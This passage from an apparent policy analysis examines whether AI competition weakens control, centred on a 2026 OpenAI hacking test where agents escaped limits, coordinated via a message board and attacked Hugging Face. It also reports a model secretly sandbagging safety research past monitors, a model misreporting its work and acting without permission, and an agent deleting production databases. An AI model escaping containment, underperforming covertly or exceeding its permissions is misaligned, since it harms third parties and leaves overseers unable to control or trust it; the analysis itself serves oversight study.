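**OpenAI let the tests continue after an alert.** Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI took the message board offline on July 5 and later agents built another. Resuming testing on July 7 may have mattered more, because a longer pause could have given the people who knew about the board time to tell those fixing the server.

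OpenAI does not explain why its on-call staff thought the June test could continue. They may have expected agents in a hacking test to behave like hackers. If so, the mistake was easy to make without pressure from rivals, and clearer rules about when to stop a test could have prevented it.

Assigning each cause a share of the blame makes little sense. The agents would have had less reason to cheat if none of their tasks had been impossible, and OpenAI might have caught them before they reached Hugging Face if it had monitored them well.

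### From a test to a product

This was an internal evaluation with OpenAI's production safeguards disabled, including standing instructions, automatic reviews of the agents' actions, and filters that block dangerous hacking requests.

These differences were large. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its production set-up could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it checked. The attack is therefore weak evidence about how often a customer's agent would do something similar.

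Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough when a developer runs many agents. Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents in July, of which 700 joined the attack. If each agent became 100 times less likely to join, about seven still would. The number might be lower, because fewer agents would probably have influenced one another less, but it took only one agent to start the message board.

The attack is much better evidence about internal deployment, because the model most responsible was one that customers could neither buy nor reject.

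### Pressure to release

The strongest testimony about competition comes from a New York Times investigation, whose opening appears in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed "as quickly as possible to release the A.I. models on time". The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

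This is better evidence than most staff testimony because the newspaper saw messages from the time and did not have to rely entirely on the employees' memories. The employees' warning also came before the attack and was about the same kind of safeguard that was missing in July.

But a company may set a release date for reasons other than competition. Even a monopolist wants to launch products on time, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. The Financial Times drew a more direct link to a competitor. According to Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had used "increasingly aggressive training methods in its race against Anthropic", that it had received a warning about a "breakaway hacking incident", and that staff were unsurprised when one occurred.

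The release deadline also doesn't fully explain the attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage. But the same tests included GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards its products need. Delays to internal research could also slow later releases.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as systems become more capable. His criticism is easier to judge because he made it under his own name. But a company without rivals could also work by trial and error, so his criticism doesn't show that competition contributed.

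None of this testimony shows what OpenAI would have done without competitors. Suppose executives would dismiss such a warning 60% of the time if they had close rivals and 40% of the time if they didn't. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that rivals influenced the decision should then raise that estimate to only 60% after learning of one dismissed warning. It would be better to compare this case with how OpenAI responded to similar warnings when its lead was larger, but there is no public record of such a response.

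OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October, including two who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI told NPR that it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The dispute is poor evidence about what caused the July attack, but if the researchers are right, outsiders may find it harder to investigate the next one.

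### Other sites and other developers

Besides Hugging Face, the outside targets included a German software wiki. Researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on the wiki, which had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026), although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. Researchers soon found signs of the agents on at least 12 more websites.

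In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no access to private information at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Transluce, an independent AI research group, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the other activity it found to OpenAI.

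Most of these incidents seem to have done little damage, but they suggest that OpenAI's difficulty in observing its agents lasted for months and affected training as well as testing. They do not show that control had declined, because OpenAI may have been no better at observing its agents in earlier years, when the agents were less capable of causing trouble.

Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic's models broke into three companies during tests, and the 44 incidents that METR documented came from a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These incidents make it harder to blame OpenAI's management alone. Competition could have contributed to them, since the four companies are rivals, but so could the growing capability of their models.

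OpenAI reports an incident that occurred while the UK's AI Security Institute was running hacking tests on OpenAI models, with internet access and without some safeguards. The institute is part of the government and has no product to release before a rival, so commercial pressure on it is an unlikely explanation. The case suggests that risky testing conditions can lead to incidents without such pressure. Competition could still have affected the models themselves, which OpenAI developed.

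In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that its monitors had mostly missed this.

### Failures at customers

Customers have lost control of agents too. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production databases in April was in ordinary commercial use. The 290 reports of agents mishandling files also show that such failures happen outside AI developers.

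These failures usually differ from the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents got around barriers meant to contain them. Customers often give an agent enough access to do serious damage. A simple permission limit or a separate backup could prevent many of these losses, even if the agent made the same mistake.

The public accounts do not show that customers gave agents this access because their competitors had done so. Convenience is often a sufficient explanation, since people tire of approving requests whether or not their company has rivals. Only records of why companies changed their permissions could show whether competition contributed.

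### How much of the chain holds?

The incidents leave little doubt that weak control can lead to actual loss of control, the last link in the causal chain. OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face agree that the agents escaped their limits and did damage before anyone stopped them. The PocketOS case shows that customers can lose control too, though through a more ordinary kind of failure.

There is also good evidence that OpenAI's decisions made the systems it ran internally harder to control. The company ran highly persistent agents without monitoring their reasoning, and its later experiments suggest that its existing production safeguards would have made an attack much less likely. The evidence about products is weaker, because they normally have the safeguards that were missing from the July tests.

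The evidence that pressure changed those decisions is suggestive. Anthropic cited its rivals when it dropped a promise. The OpenAI emails, however, concern an actual practice, which executives reportedly said they left unchanged because of the release schedule. If the employees' account is accurate, a deadline contributed to a real weakness in control.

It is less certain that rivals created that deadline. The Financial Times report suggests that Anthropic did, but OpenAI also needed to earn revenue and sell shares. If internal records showed that OpenAI hurried these tests to keep up with Anthropic, and would otherwise have added monitoring, the Hugging Face attack would be the first well-documented case in which all four links held.

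## Can one developer hold back without losing its position?

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI shelved a finished model and Anthropic put off training its next one. In most race models, a developer that holds back alone loses ground. If neither company lost ground, competitive pressure may be weaker than those models assume. But a developer that gives up little will lose little however strong the pressure is, so these decisions are a good test only if the companies gave up a lot.

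### The model that missed the bar

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the release on September 28. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission, and at times used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

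OpenAI's reasons for holding this model back bear directly on operator control, because operators find it harder to direct an agent that exceeds its permissions and harder to observe one that misreports its work. But customers would have disliked the same faults, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales as well as the public.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and its safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated November 17. Customers waited only two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new model, depending on when in October the shelved one would have come out. They could keep using the original Astra in the meantime.

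Investors did not obviously lose interest either. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the day after the decision, OpenAI presented new products designed to make AI more independent. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Delaying the listing could be a larger sacrifice than shelving the model, although a summer of security incidents would have made shares harder to sell anyway.

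### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30, Amodei announced three kinds of restraint at Anthropic:

- The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

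Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security for its model files and better alignment. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment. Its existing products stayed on sale. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

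Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller median estimate of the training delay's effect on dangerous capabilities, 2 to 3 days, though the model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

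Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei counted the time until training starts and Lifland counted the time until dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's other research continues during the six-week delay, so the January run can use better methods than a November run would have.

The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect if Anthropic keeps it up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting would delay superintelligence (ASI). The table compares these results with Lifland's medians for two earlier milestones, and includes the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

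| Waiting period, kept throughout the takeoff | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

A developer that waits before using a new model loses less time than the full length of the wait, because its researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. If the new model would double the speed of research, for example, researchers would get as much done in a 14-day wait with the old model as in 7 days with the new one. Each wait would then set the developer back 7 days, for a total of 35 days over five generations of models.

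In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might give alignment research "even an extra year or two". Anthropic's own measures would add a small fraction of that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants the companies to stop, was scathing about the 14-day wait. He assumed for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits would add only 84 days, even if all capabilities research stopped during each one.

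It is also uncertain whether Anthropic would have started training in November. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models and been planning to spend the time on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic could answer the question by showing an outside evaluator the schedule it had before the decision.

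### What the delays cost

Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, so investors could react at once. Its shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh, a technology writer. Investors therefore did not treat the delay as a serious loss. But the shares had already risen about 10% before the news, from below $83 the week before, so the further 8% could easily have had other causes.

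In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with American export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported. This is a better test of how a short absence from the market affects a developer's position, because Anthropic did not choose it. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. In September, Karpf still described Anthropic as winning the AI race, with two consecutive profitable quarters.

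Anthropic could evidently survive several weeks without its best products. But customers may forgive a company more readily for obeying a government order than for holding products back by choice, and OpenAI could not take full advantage of Anthropic's absence because it soon faced restrictions too.

A similar problem affects the autumn decisions. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI about as much as the delay slowed Anthropic. If so, neither developer held back while its main rival worked at full speed, and each risked its position less than it would have by holding back alone. No public evidence shows that a competitor sped up to exploit either decision, or slowed down in response. Anthropic's delay became public only on November 30, so it is too early to know how rivals will respond.

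The evidence so far suggests that a leading developer can delay for a few weeks without losing its position, but it does not show that one could wait a year. Gan's model concerns restraint that lasts throughout the takeoff, and in it unilateral restraint reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule does.

### Models that stay inside

A developer that shelves a product or pauses general releases can still use the model in-house to build its successors. It loses revenue but keeps its technical lead, and its staff are still exposed if control of the model fails. The 14-day wait is short, but it is significant because it restricts the internal use that matters most to the race. It may also be long enough for Anthropic to learn whether it can follow such a rule.

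### The letter and the three steps

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,386 people have signed, including Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The letter says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but it does not ask for a slowdown itself.

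The 1,386 signatories know the pressure from experience, but they all signed the same text, so their signatures aren't independent evidence. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A company that doesn't want to stop benefits from saying that its rivals leave it no choice.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a more practical reason for signing. He thought the letter would help establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate, and he wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. If the race is a trust game, it helps if each developer knows that the others would also prefer to slow down.

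Amodei's September essay went further, with a three-step plan. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China. He considered the plan urgent because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do.

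Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and that step need not slow it down. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already objected to slowing down. Agreeing did not commit any of them to a date or a limit.

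In November, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland replied that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants American developers to pause their research as soon as possible to show China that they are serious about negotiating one.

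### Whose interest?

Some critics think Amodei wants regulation because it would help Anthropic. The Washington Examiner ran an opinion article headlined *Anthropic Armageddon: Dario Amodei’s doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition*. Karpf argues that the rules Amodei supports would require rivals to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

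Whether a rule helps the leader depends on its design. The leader keeps its lead if every developer may improve its models by only a fixed amount each year, but if the rule slows only the most capable models, the others can catch up and the leader loses the most. A 60-day wait for models with significantly greater capabilities would be closer to the second kind of rule, because a developer that was only catching up might not have to wait.

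Other critics see the companies' statements as a substitute for outside regulation. Karpf thinks Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, and cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could hold AI companies liable for harm much more aggressively. This criticism fits the voluntary measures better than the law Amodei proposed, which would let the government block both the release and the internal use of a dangerous model. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and says that compliance should not protect companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

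Mowshowitz instead objects that Anthropic's safety practices are still badly inadequate, so encouraging rivals to copy them does not justify racing those rivals to superintelligence.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to regulation itself. He said a new agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American driving-licence offices known for long queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers carried on (Fortune, 2026). If Sacks is right about China, a common rule for American companies would leave much of the competitive pressure in place.

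### The White House Accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Basu describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but as Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, it creates no legally binding rules. It does mention possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

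Developers that sign the Accord can still decide how fast to train, how much computing power to use for capability research and when to release a model. Good audits could nonetheless weaken the incentive to cut safeguards, because each developer would know that its rivals had to meet the same standard. But if each company can choose and pay its auditor, the auditors may compete by being lenient, as the garages in New York and Chile did. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

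### What an evaluator could see

Embedded evaluators could supply many of the records that are missing from the public evidence. Under Amodei's September proposal, they would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Such access could help to answer several questions about competition:

| Question | Useful record |
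|---|---|
| Did Anthropic really delay its training run? | The planned use of its chips before and after the decision |
| Does it keep to the 14-day wait? | Logs of which models its researchers use |
| Do rivals' launches shorten safety tests? | Test plans, changes to them and the messages explaining the changes |
| Do developers stop misbehaving agents quickly? | Times of alerts, reviews and shutdowns |

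An evaluator who saw only the finished safety report could not answer any of these questions. The earliest versions of the plans matter most, because a developer can explain a decision differently once it knows the result.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that banks accept supervisors because the law requires them, and thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Expelling the evaluators would embarrass Anthropic, which gives them some power, but probably not enough if they found something that threatened a major release. The AI Futures Project supports Amodei's proposal to make evaluators' access compulsory.

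### Agreeing to slow down

Developers that wanted to slow down together would face a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without considering the justification, including agreements among competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could look like an agreement of this kind, because the developers would be agreeing to stop making and releasing products.

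Felstead examines a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and the others pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves.

| Version of the scheme | Legal risk | Practical weakness |
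|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Intermediate; a court might still see a joint restriction | One developer's failed test stops another's work |
| The developers sign a formal agreement with one another | High | Developers may be afraid to sign it |

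The promises, checks and penalties that would make a pause credible would also help to prove an illegal agreement. Courts might not accept safety as a defence. When engineers banned competitive bidding, the Supreme Court rejected their argument that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the agreement. But a company that lost could owe three times what the court found the pause had cost customers.

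Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of a joint pause. If the leading developers agreed not to release better models, they could keep selling the old ones without fear of being overtaken, and might charge more for them. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, told federal regulators that many collaborations between competitors are beneficial, and that the test should be whether they hurt consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A joint pause would deliberately restrict output and suppress innovation, at least for a while. Developers can probably do much more together on safety research, because sharing something like a method for detecting deceptive models has neither effect.

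The Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry in February 2026 into what collaboration they should allow. The agencies could issue new guidance on when they would weigh the benefits of a pause, but it would not bind state attorneys general or stop customers from suing. Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He did not expect Congress to pass one soon.
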